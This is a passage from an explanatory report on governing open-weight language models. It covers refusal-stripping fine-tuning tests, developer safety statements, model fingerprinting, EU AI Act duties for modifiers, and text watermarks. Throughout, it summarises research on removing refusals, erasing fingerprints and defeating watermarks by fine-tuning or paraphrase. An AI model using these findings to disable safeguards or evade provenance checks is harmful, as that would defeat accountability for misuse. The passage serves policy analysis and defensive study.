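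METR's review was better than no outside check, but it was narrow, and OpenAI set its scope. It covered only suggestions that OpenAI's staff could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's request.

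Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found published tampering tests only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers may have run such tests, but they can't use unpublished results to support a public promise.

The practice has spread a little in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the testing of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cybersecurity tasks. It concluded that these versions gave no more help than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. The company says developers can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model.

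Its account is less informative than OpenAI's, however. It gives no scores or budget for the fine-tuning. It also describes training the models to comply but not to get better at dangerous tasks, whereas OpenAI did both.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more gradually in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In a framework written with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release, but the framework includes no results from such a test for GLM-5.3.

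### A statement a developer can defend

A careful developer can still say something useful. It has to name the file, the date and the effort behind each test, and report what failed. For the original chat model in the tax case, the statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

> This statement covers one file, which you can identify by the signature we published with it. It does not cover modified copies. On 1 October 2026, the file refused 962 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our published test. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even if its purpose is harmless. Before training, we removed text on the biology topics listed below. On 2 October, the file correctly answered 26% of our multiple-choice questions on those topics, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The file can still use such information if someone puts it in the prompt. Between 5 and 30 October, four of our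 engineers spent $300,000 on computing to fine-tune this file for harm. This removed the refusals and raised the biology score to 34%. The best open-weight model available on 30 October scored 60%. We did not test a greater effort.

Each sentence in this statement describes something the developer did or saw, so the developer can know whether it is true. The developer doesn't claim that the model is safe and admits that one of the two safeguards failed, so the statement would make a poor advertisement.

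Much of this could go in a model card, the document developers publish with a model to describe it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety section with the date and method of each evaluation and a warning that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified copies. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data or methods, so the card would need a new date and results for each version.

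Anyone with suitable hardware could repeat the refusal test and the biology questions. A personal computer would be enough for a small model, but only well-funded organisations could test the largest ones. Developers can't always publish their most sensitive test questions, so a government institute or another trusted evaluator would have to run the ones they withhold.

The fine-tuning result is harder to check. A university or a competitor could spend $300,000 on its own attempt. If that attempt reached 50% on the biology test, the developer's statement would still be true, because it covers only what four engineers achieved in October, but it would no longer be a reliable guide to the risk.

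An outside attempt also can't show whether the four engineers really tried. The developer wants to release its model, so it has a reason to be satisfied with a low score. A reviewer would need to see the methods and training records, ideally early enough to ask for more work, and be free to publish an unfavourable opinion. METR had some of this access for gpt-oss, but it wasn't completely free to publish such an opinion.

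Checking a developer's claim that it removed text from its training data requires access to that data. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and training data, and held back only the documents they had filtered out. Most commercial developers publish far less, so they would have to give an auditor access to their data.

A named company that signs such a statement risks its reputation if it lies, and perhaps more, depending on the law. But the statement would do little for the private person in the tax case, because it doesn't cover their modified copy.

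## Fine-tuned copies: tracing their origin and deciding who answers for them

The developer's statement covers one file. Before relying on it for a particular copy, a person must check whether the copy is that file. If it isn't, they need to know which model the copy came from and who answers for the changes.

### Identifying an exact file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with that hash. Changing the last digit of a single weight changes about half the bits of the hash, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one.

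Anyone who downloads the original chat model in the tax case can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. But an intruder who replaced the model on a website could also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the hash. It publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the hash. Large models come as many files, so a developer would normally hash each file and sign the list of hashes.

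A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for exactly these files. A failed check shows much less, because a hash doesn't measure how different two files are. The tax copy fails the check, but so does a copy whose owner only rounded the weights to save memory, as many home users do. The check can't distinguish light rounding from the removal of every refusal. The modifier can sign the tax copy with their own key, but this helps only if people know whose key it is.

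### Comparing two models

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually moves them only a little. A weight-by-weight comparison of the chat model and the tax copy will therefore show a correlation close to 1, while the correlation between two separately trained models is usually close to 0.

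A modifier who wants to hide a model's origin can spoil this comparison without changing what the model does. Suppose the model multiplies by a matrix *A* and then immediately by a matrix *B*, so only the product *AB* affects the output. The modifier picks an invertible matrix *R* and replaces *A* with *AR* and *B* with *R*⁻¹*B*. The product is still *AB*, but neither matrix resembles the original.

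A good test therefore compares quantities that such tricks don't change, such as the product itself. HuRef does this. Another method, REEF, feeds the same texts to both models and compares the resulting patterns of numbers in their layers. Neither method needs a mark planted in advance, so both can be used on models released years ago.

REEF's developers reported that it withstands fine-tuning, the deletion of weights and the merging of models. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAME* that any of these changes can affect evidence that depends on a model's weights or internal patterns, including evidence from HuRef and REEF. But their experiments, which compare only planted marks, don't show how often either method would fail.

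Before accusing anyone, an investigator needs to know how often a test matches unrelated models. A similarity score of 0.9 doesn't show this by itself, so someone has to run the test on many pairs of models known to be unrelated and count the false matches. The false match rate has to be very low if a host wants to scan everything it stores. With 3 million public models on Hugging Face, a test that wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false matches for each original.

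If the accountancy firm offers the tax copy only through its own service, an outsider can't see the weights and can only compare behaviour, by sending both models unusual questions and looking for shared quirks. Shared quirks are weaker evidence than matching weights, because two models may behave alike if one learned from the other's answers or both learned from the same text.

Asking a model where it came from doesn't help. When Song and colleagues asked a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B what its watermark was, the output gave the watermark as "This model is trained by OpenAI". After more fine-tuning, the answer to a similar question was "GPT-3.5".

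### A disputed origin: Pangu and Qwen

A 2025 dispute shows how hard these comparisons can be to interpret. That summer, Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. A group calling itself HonestAGI soon posted an analysis on GitHub and argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B without saying so.

HonestAGI had measured how widely certain weights in each layer spread around their average. Across the layers, the two models' values had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu then supported the accusation.

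The high correlation of 0.927 comes from comparing short lists of numbers, with one value per layer, rather than the models' billions of weights. Models with similar designs may well produce similar lists, so how suspicious the result is depends on how often unrelated models score as high. Measuring that requires a large set of models whose origins are known.

The accusers were also difficult to hold accountable for their claim. HonestAGI and the supposed insider were both anonymous, so neither risked its reputation if the accusation was false. Huawei had a reputation at stake and held the training records that could have settled the matter, but it did not include them in its denial.

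### Planting a fingerprint before release

A developer can make later tests easier by planting a fingerprint in the model before releasing it. Developers usually do this by training the model to give an odd response to a secret phrase, but later fine-tuning can overwrite that response. SAME, which Song and colleagues presented in November 2026, is designed to prevent this by tying the fingerprint to the model's general ability to understand language.

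A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. SAME gives every token a second, random embedding, which the developer keeps secret. The developer trains the model on about 51,500 instructions, presenting each one in both the ordinary and the secret embeddings with the same target answer, so the model learns to read both. The developer also uses 20 examples, presented only in the secret embeddings, to train the model to answer questions about its watermark with a special marker. To test a suspect copy, the developer asks those questions in the secret embeddings and counts how often the marker appears.

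Song and colleagues planted the fingerprint in Qwen3-8B, trained the model further and tested it on nine datasets. The marker appeared every time. Several older methods did well on some datasets but were less consistent. BadEdit, for example, produced its marker only 10.87% of the time on a general knowledge test, even though the researchers had used data from that test to plant it.

A more flexible version of the test uses new questions in the secret encoding, but its results were weaker. The model correctly classified the sentiment of 68% of the encoded sentences, compared with 95% in ordinary text. On the four-option knowledge test, it scored 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

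As a control, Song and colleagues gave the secret encoding to a version of Qwen3-8B without the fingerprint. That version scored 0% on the sentiment test, so even a mediocre score is some evidence that a model descends from the fingerprinted one. They don't report how often the 20 watermark questions would wrongly flag an unrelated model. The rate is probably very low, because nothing in an unmarked model would lead it to produce the marker, but a court would want a measured rate.

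The fingerprint also held up fairly well against deliberate removal. One attack barely affected it. Another suppressed it but also damaged the model's ordinary answers, and both recovered after more normal training. A third attack, which trained the model on slightly distorted inputs, was more successful. Afterwards, the model answered a secretly encoded question about phones with "The sum of the two numbers is 10", though its ordinary answers also got worse.

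None of these attackers knew the secret embeddings. Song and colleagues leave open whether an attack designed for this scheme could break the fingerprint without damaging the rest of the model.

The method also has practical limits. The developer has to feed numbers directly into the model's first layer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The fingerprint didn't carry over reliably when Song and colleagues trained a smaller model on the marked model's answers, so someone who copies a model's abilities this way can probably escape the test.

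The same direct access could help a false accuser. A person who searches long enough may find embeddings that make somebody else's model produce a chosen word, and then claim to have planted them. A developer can protect itself by publishing a hash of its secret embeddings before release. The hash reveals nothing useful about the embeddings, but it lets the developer prove later that they existed before the model was released.

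### What a match proves

A reliable match shows that two models share ancestry. A comparison of weights alone doesn't show which came first, since both could descend from a third model. A fingerprint that the developer planted before release, and can date, shows which model was derived from the other.

In the tax case, a match would show that the tax copy descends from the chat model. It wouldn't show who did the fine-tuning, whether they meant to weaken the refusals, or whether someone else changed the copy further before the accountancy firm downloaded it. A username on the upload page is some evidence of who published the file, but not of who made it.

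It also wouldn't show which party caused the wrong answer about home offices. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model so that people can rerun the problem on it. If the base model doesn't misbehave under standard tests, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation or to how someone used the model.

Because the weights are open, anyone who still has the original file can run this test. It has to be repeated many times, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If the original is right 95 times out of 100 and the tax copy only 40 times, the fine-tuning very probably caused the drop, but that doesn't show whether the modifier was careless.

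### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose AI models on the *provider*, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free, but only if the model is supplied as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned copy may therefore fall outside these rules.

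The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, large-scale risk from the most capable models). As an indicator, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

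Suppose the chat model has 70 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. The threshold is then 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The original training therefore used about 7 trillion tokens, and a modifier would need about 2.4 trillion to reach the threshold.

If someone strips the model's refusals with a fine-tune of 10²⁰ operations, they can train on about 240 million tokens. That is more than enough to remove refusals, but the compute is only one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The modifier therefore doesn't become a provider, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require them to document the change, test the result or warn anyone who downloads it.

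If modifiers neither know nor can estimate how much computation went into the original model, the Commission uses a fallback threshold of one third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²), or one third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model. In the example, the threshold could therefore be thirty times lower if the developer doesn't disclose the figure, but the fine-tune would still be more than 300 times too small to reach it.

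The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model, and it didn't want to treat people who modify small models more harshly. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says its approach may change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as support for innovation, since most people who build on existing models face no new duties. That aim is reasonable for the person who made the tax copy, but computing power is a poor measure of harm because the tests of safeguards showed that removing refusals takes very little of it.

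A lawyer could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation it takes. The guidelines describe the one-third threshold as indicative and require case-by-case assessment. They aren't legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and its FAQ describes the threshold almost as a fixed rule.

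A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. The required copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

When the person who modified a model has no duty to assess its systemic risks, the original developer may not have one either. The Act presumes systemic risk only in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the developer of the chat model has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model individually. In the example, nobody has to assess the stripped copy under these rules.

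Stricter enforcement since the summer of 2026 doesn't change this, because it targets providers, and most modifiers aren't providers. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first formal requests for information went out to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

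### Open-source exemptions and Article 25

The Act exempts providers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. None of the exemptions apply to systemic-risk models.

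To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission says a licence fails this test if it bans commercial use or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence, which obliges some large businesses to sign a separate agreement, would probably fail too.

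Article 25 of the Act sets out when other companies become providers, but it covers only high-risk AI *systems*. A system is the whole product people use, including the interface as well as the model. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use.

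Article 25 probably doesn't apply to the accountancy firm while its chatbot only answers tax questions. If the firm used the same chatbot to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think this would be true even if a human checked every result.

Article 25 will not have practical effect for some time. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that the amendment postpones compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and the division of duties between companies. EU product liability law has its own concept of substantial modification, under which a modifier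 can be liable even if the AI Act doesn't treat them as a provider.

### Judging the change by its risk

Hacker and Holweg want to apply the logic of Article 25 to models as well. They rely on Recital 109, an explanatory passage in the Act, which limits a provider's duties after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning itself. The recital could refer only to original developers who update their own models. They argue that it must also cover anyone else who modifies a model, because the original developer often won't know about the change.

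The main example is an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new model, because the original developer didn't make the change and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system even if it mostly produces hate.

One proposal would keep the one-third computation threshold but add *consequence scanning*, a structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. If the review found major risks, the modifier would become a provider, however little computation they used. Well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, but hate speech would not, nor would news reports about named people, since the model might learn to make false accusations against them. The review would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a sensitive archive.

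This test fits the problem better than computing power alone, but it depends on modifiers examining their own work honestly, which someone who strips refusals on purpose would not do. Its outcome is also harder to predict, because the person who made the tax copy would have to decide whether weakened refusals are a "major" risk, and might first need to run tests they can't afford. Hacker and Holweg concede that the wording of Article 25 points towards lighter duties for modifiers, and that only a court can settle the question.

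In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications when they assess risk. They would have governments directly regulate developers who modify models only if these measures leave too much harm.

One possible approach to regulating people who modify AI models would cover only modified versions of models that are already regulated. Modifiers would have duties if they had knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe the change could create unacceptable risk. Heavy use of computing power could be one such reason. They would have to register with an authority, explain what they had changed and why, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

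Williams and colleagues also suggest a possible exemption if the original developer has shown that a model can't pose unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. This would give developers a reason to run the worst-case tests that most skip.

The approaches lead to different answers for the same modification. The table assumes that the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that the regulation sketched by Williams and colleagues would cover it.

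| Modification | One-third line | One-third line plus consequence scanning | Knowledge or reason to suspect risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small tax fine-tune that weakens refusals by accident | No provider duties | Duties only if the review finds major risk | Duties only if the modifier had reason to suspect unacceptable risk |
| Fine-tune of 10²⁰ operations that strips refusals on purpose | No provider duties | Probably duties | Duties |
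| Retraining with 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on harmless text | Provider duties | Provider duties | Possibly duties, because of the computing power used |

The test based on knowledge is the fairest to someone who fine-tunes a model for tax work, and it also catches someone who deliberately strips out safeguards, but it is hard to enforce. Williams and colleagues expected thousands of modifiers around the world, many of them individuals or small firms, and admit that some would ignore the rules if they thought they wouldn't be caught. A registration requirement would therefore mostly reach modifiers who were already willing to comply.

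Duties on original developers are easier to enforce because these developers are fewer and easier to find. But Williams and colleagues say many of the duties they considered would be impractical for open models, whose developers give up control of the copies. A developer can still test likely modifications before release, leave a safety margin and tell modifiers what it knows about the risks.

How urgent this is depends partly on how much harm modified models cause. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, and suggest that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. In a clearer example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

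A narrower approach is to ban certain models because of their purpose. In 2025 the British government proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such a rule applies to individuals as well as companies, regardless of how much computing power was used.

### What licences can require

A licence can impose conditions that the AI Act doesn't, such as requiring people who modify a model to credit the original developer, pass on the same terms or avoid certain uses. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, requires people who redistribute a modified version to keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but it doesn't prohibit them from removing the model's refusals.

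Some developers' terms forbid users to bypass a model's safety features, and Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such terms. In the EU, however, a developer whose licence bans the removal of safeguards may lose the open-source exemptions. The European Commission accepts reasonable safety limits on how people *use* an open-source model, but says they must be free to *modify* it without restrictions. This wouldn't affect developers of systemic-risk models, who don't get the exemptions anyway.

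The developer is the main party who can enforce the licence, whatever its terms. To do so, it has to find the copy, show that it descends from the licensed model, identify who modified it and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. A planted fingerprint helps only with showing descent. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on a contract with somebody it has never met. The private person who got bad tax advice is not a party to that contract.

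As with Kimi K3's licence, these terms can realistically be enforced mainly against businesses that operate openly, and an anonymous uploader has little reason to read them.

### What hosts can require

A host is in a better position to act because the file has to pass through its servers. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is the provider, so the host has no duty to document or test the model. Other EU rules require hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. However, a language model with weakened refusals isn't usually illegal in itself.

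A host can set stricter rules of its own. It can require a description of the fine-tuning data, ask which model the copy came from, and remove files or accounts that break its terms. Hugging Face's model pages have a field for the base model, but uploaders can leave it blank or fill it in falsely.

The host could check that answer, since it often has both files and can compare the weights without asking anyone's permission. It could then show the likely ancestor on the page, along with the test's error rate. This would cost little compared with training a model, and it would help the accountancy firm find out what it had downloaded. The comparison would show where the model came from, but the host would need separate tests to find out whether the copy's refusals still worked.

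Even a diligent host has limited power over the uploader. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If a host deletes such a copy, the uploader can open another account, move to a more tolerant site or share the file directly. Requiring proof of identity would make this harder, but it would also deter honest modifiers with good reasons to stay anonymous.

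Deletion also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. If the private person downloaded the tax copy without an account, the host would have no address to send a warning to.

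## Marking outputs: watermarks and signed metadata

Testing a model's origin requires the model, or at least a way to send it questions. Someone who finds the home-office advice from the tax case on a website has only the text. A mark in the output might help them. It could be a watermark or *signed metadata*, which is a label attached to a file and sealed with a cryptographic key. Both are easiest to use when a company produces the output on its own servers. European and Californian laws now require such marks in some cases, so it matters how useful they are when the model runs on a user's machine.

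### How a text watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in 2023, and researchers call it KGW. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It combines the last token, or the last few, with a secret key.
2. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce it.
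3. It adds a small bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, then turns the scores into probabilities.
4. It picks a token in the usual way and starts again with a new split.

The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model has no preference between the lists, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 71%. If the model is 99% sure of a red token, such as the last word of a famous quotation, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to 7%. The watermark therefore builds up where many words would fit, so a table of tax rates can contain very little of it.

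The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's question. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, *G* of them are green and the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the usual test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a text contains 90, *z* is 6.5, and an unmarked text would score that high by chance less than once in a billion times. A text of 50 tokens with the same share of green ones has a *z* of only 3.3, so short texts give much weaker evidence.

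Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold. Flagging every 200-token text with at least 61 green tokens gives a false-alarm rate of just under 5%. Raising the threshold to 65 lowers the rate to about 1%, but the detector then misses more marked texts.

### Putting the mark in the weights

A hosted service can apply the KGW watermark to everything it produces because it runs the decoder, but a home user can leave it out. *The Stable Signature* (2023), by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, notes that users of the open image model Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by disabling one line of code.

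A developer that wants to watermark text from an open-weight model therefore has to change the weights so that the model favours certain tokens even with an ordinary decoder. One method is *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" whose decoder adds a watermark. The student can learn from the teacher's finished texts or from its probabilities for every next token, which give more detail. Chenchen Gu and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a model can learn a watermark this way, but also that further training on ordinary text removes it. They suggested that the method might still suit chat models, which they thought users were unlikely to fine-tune further. People have since made so many modified copies of open chat models that this assumption is hard to rely on.

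Later methods differ in where they put the mark:

- *GaussMark* adds random noise to some of the existing weights and keeps the noise as its key. The detector checks whether moving the weights further in that direction would make the text more probable. This requires running the text through the model, which takes far more computing than counting green tokens.
- *OpenMark*, the method introduced in *OpenMarkX*, trains the model and the watermark pattern together, so that the pattern is one the model can learn. It also estimates which changes to the weights would erase the mark fastest and trains the model to resist them.
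- The method in *OpenStamp* changes only the last layer. The model's internal summary of the text so far selects from a fixed set of green lists, and passages with similar meanings tend to select the same ones. The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original.

The last of these, like the scheme by Christ and colleagues, works only if the original values stay secret, so it is too late to use it on a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

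The marks reduce quality only slightly. OpenMark lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by less than half a percentage point on each of four tests.

### Whether the mark survives modification

Gloaguen and colleagues tested five marks of this kind in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They modified the marked models in ways people ordinarily do, had each one write 100 continuations of news-style texts, and ran the detectors at a 5% false-alarm rate. At that setting, a detector flags about 5% of unmarked texts, so a detection rate close to 5% for a modified model means that the mark has gone.

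Before any changes, the detectors found between 81% and 99% of the marked texts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits made little difference, and deleting up to half of them usually didn't either. Both techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark.

Fine-tuning did much more damage. After 500 steps of training all the weights on ordinary web text, detection fell to between 9% and 48%, depending on the method. After 2,500 steps, the highest detection rate for any method was 29%. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the model, did less damage to most of the watermarks. With only 100 texts in each test, the percentages could be off by up to ten points, but that is too little to explain the decline.

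Training on maths problems weakened the watermarks less than training on web text did, at least when the models then wrote news. Detection dropped significantly further when they wrote about maths. The tax copy would probably lose its watermark first in its answers about tax, the ones people would most want to trace.

One reason for the decline is that ordinary text contains plenty of red tokens, so each training step teaches the model to use them again. *OpenMarkX* reports that the mark survived fine-tuning on text that carried the same watermark. But people who modify a model have no reason to use such text, and most couldn't get it.

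Watermarks survive fine-tuning better when the model has seen more watermarked text in training. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model, comparing marks learned from 40 million tokens and from about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector found the mark in 66% of texts from the first model and 91% from the second. A third model, trained from scratch on 9 billion watermarked tokens, reached 96%. Fine-tuning on web text still weakened all three marks, and giving a large modern model this much exposure would be expensive.

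OpenMark is a clear improvement on the earlier methods. Its tests used 5,000 texts per model instead of 100. In Llama 3, the detector found 99% of marked texts before the model was changed, at a 5% false-alarm rate. This fell to 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems and to 37% after 1,500. The corresponding figures for the best of the older methods were 48% and 23%. Fine-tuning on programming tasks gave almost the same results for OpenMark, 71% and 39%.

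The method in *OpenStamp*, published in August 2026, also held up better than its predecessors in most tests. One test trained a marked Llama 2 model on instructions and answers, as people do to turn a basic model into a chat model. At a stricter 1% false-alarm rate, the detector still found all of the news texts but only 70% of the model's answers to instructions, which are closer to what a chat user would produce. The older scheme by Christ and colleagues did about as well on those answers.

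The developers also attacked the mark by resetting the model's last layer and training a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's text was still poor. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text, was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Continued training on web text was a better attack and weakened every mark they tested, though their own lasted longest.

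*MarkTune* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its method starts from GaussMark and trains the model further, rewarding text that the detector recognises and penalising a loss of quality. The paper describes the result as very robust to attacks on open weights. GaussMark did best of the five marks when Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on web text, but detection still fell to 48% after 500 steps and 29% after 2,500. These papers use different models, training data and false-alarm rates, so ranking their methods is risky. None shows that a mark would survive someone who keeps training the model to remove it.

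### Whether a detection could support an accusation

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 texts, 200 of which come from a marked Llama 3 model that somebody has fine-tuned on maths. At a 5% false-alarm rate, OpenMark's detector wrongly flags 40 of the other 800. It correctly flags 140 of the model's texts if the model was fine-tuned for 300 steps, but only 74 if it was fine-tuned for 1,500. The table also shows results for a stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate.

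| Fine-tuning steps | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed texts | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 5% | 140 | 40 | 60 | 78% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 74 | 40 | 126 | 65% |
| 300 | 1% | 86 | 8 | 114 | 91% |
| 1,500 | 1% | 34 | 8 | 166 | 81% |

At the 5% threshold, between a fifth and a third of the accusations would be false. That is too many to justify punishing anyone, although a flag could be a reason to look more closely. With the stricter threshold, fewer people would be falsely accused, but the detector would miss most of the model's texts.

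These figures also hold only if a fifth of the texts come from the model. If only 20 of the 1,000 do, the detector at its best 5% setting correctly flags 14 texts and wrongly flags 49, so more than three quarters of its flags are wrong. An investigator rarely knows the true share in advance.

Several texts by the same person would be stronger evidence. If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least five of ten texts is about 6 in 100,000. But the errors may not be independent, because a person's style or subject could trigger the detector every time.

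The false-alarm rate needs checking on the kind of text the detector will be used on. OpenMark's threshold was meant to give a rate of 1%, and the measured rate was 1.06% on other human web texts, 1.28% on text from the unmarked Llama model and 0.82% on text from a Qwen model. These results are reassuring, but they don't establish the rate for tax advice or for people writing in a second language. The problem is greater for the detector in *OpenStamp*. Its typical score on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text, so no single calculation gives the chance of a false alarm.

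Marks can help distinguish one model from another. When OpenMark's developers marked three models separately, each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others'. But a correct match identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded.

### Why a perfect watermark is impossible

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can be *strong*, given certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. They assume that the attacker can do two things:

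- judge whether a changed output is still a good answer to the original request
- make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, after a feasible number of steps, can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The attacker starts with a marked text and repeatedly makes a small change, keeping it if the text is still good and undoing it otherwise. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers and depends very little on the original. Most of those answers never had a mark, so a detector with a low false-alarm rate can't flag many of them and will probably not flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

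The second assumption is more doubtful. Swapping words and rephrasing sentences might never change the order of an argument, so a watermark in that order could survive. The first assumption can also fail, because someone who knows nothing about tax may not notice that a small change has made tax advice wrong. The attack can also take hundreds of changes, which is a lot of work for one paragraph.

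Still, both assumptions are more plausible for open-weight models than in most other cases, because the attacker has a capable model that can rewrite text and compare versions. The result doesn't contradict the theorem by Christ and colleagues, which covers a weaker attacker with limited knowledge of the original weights.

Simply rewriting a text is often enough to hide its watermark from a detector. In OpenMark's own tests, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model paraphrased marked texts, and the detector found 32% of them after one round and 17% after three, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The meaning-based lists in *OpenStamp* did better in its own tests, which used a different paraphrasing set-up. After one round, its detector found 91% of the texts from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral 7B.

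### Signed metadata

Signed metadata relies on cryptographic signatures rather than statistics. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. An image generator that follows the standard writes a short statement, such as which program generated the picture and when. It adds a hash of the picture, signs the statement with a private key and attaches a certificate from a recognised authority that identifies the key's owner.

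A viewer's software checks the signature and the certificate, and the check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the statement. A valid signature practically never appears by accident, so this check has no equivalent of the watermark detector's 5% false-alarm rate.

However, the label is easy to lose. A screenshot produces a new file without it, and some websites delete metadata when people upload pictures. Plain text has nowhere to put a label, so the home-office advice could carry one in a PDF but would lose it once someone pasted the text into a web form.

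For a picture from a hosted service, the private key stays on the company's servers. A program that signs pictures on a home PC has to get a signature from somewhere, and each option has a drawback:

- **One key in every copy of the program.** Anyone who extracts it can sign any file in the developer's name. The authority can revoke the certificate, but then honest users' programs stop producing valid signatures too.
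- **A separate key for each copy.** A leak then affects only one user, but everything that person makes carries the same key, so strangers can link their pictures together.
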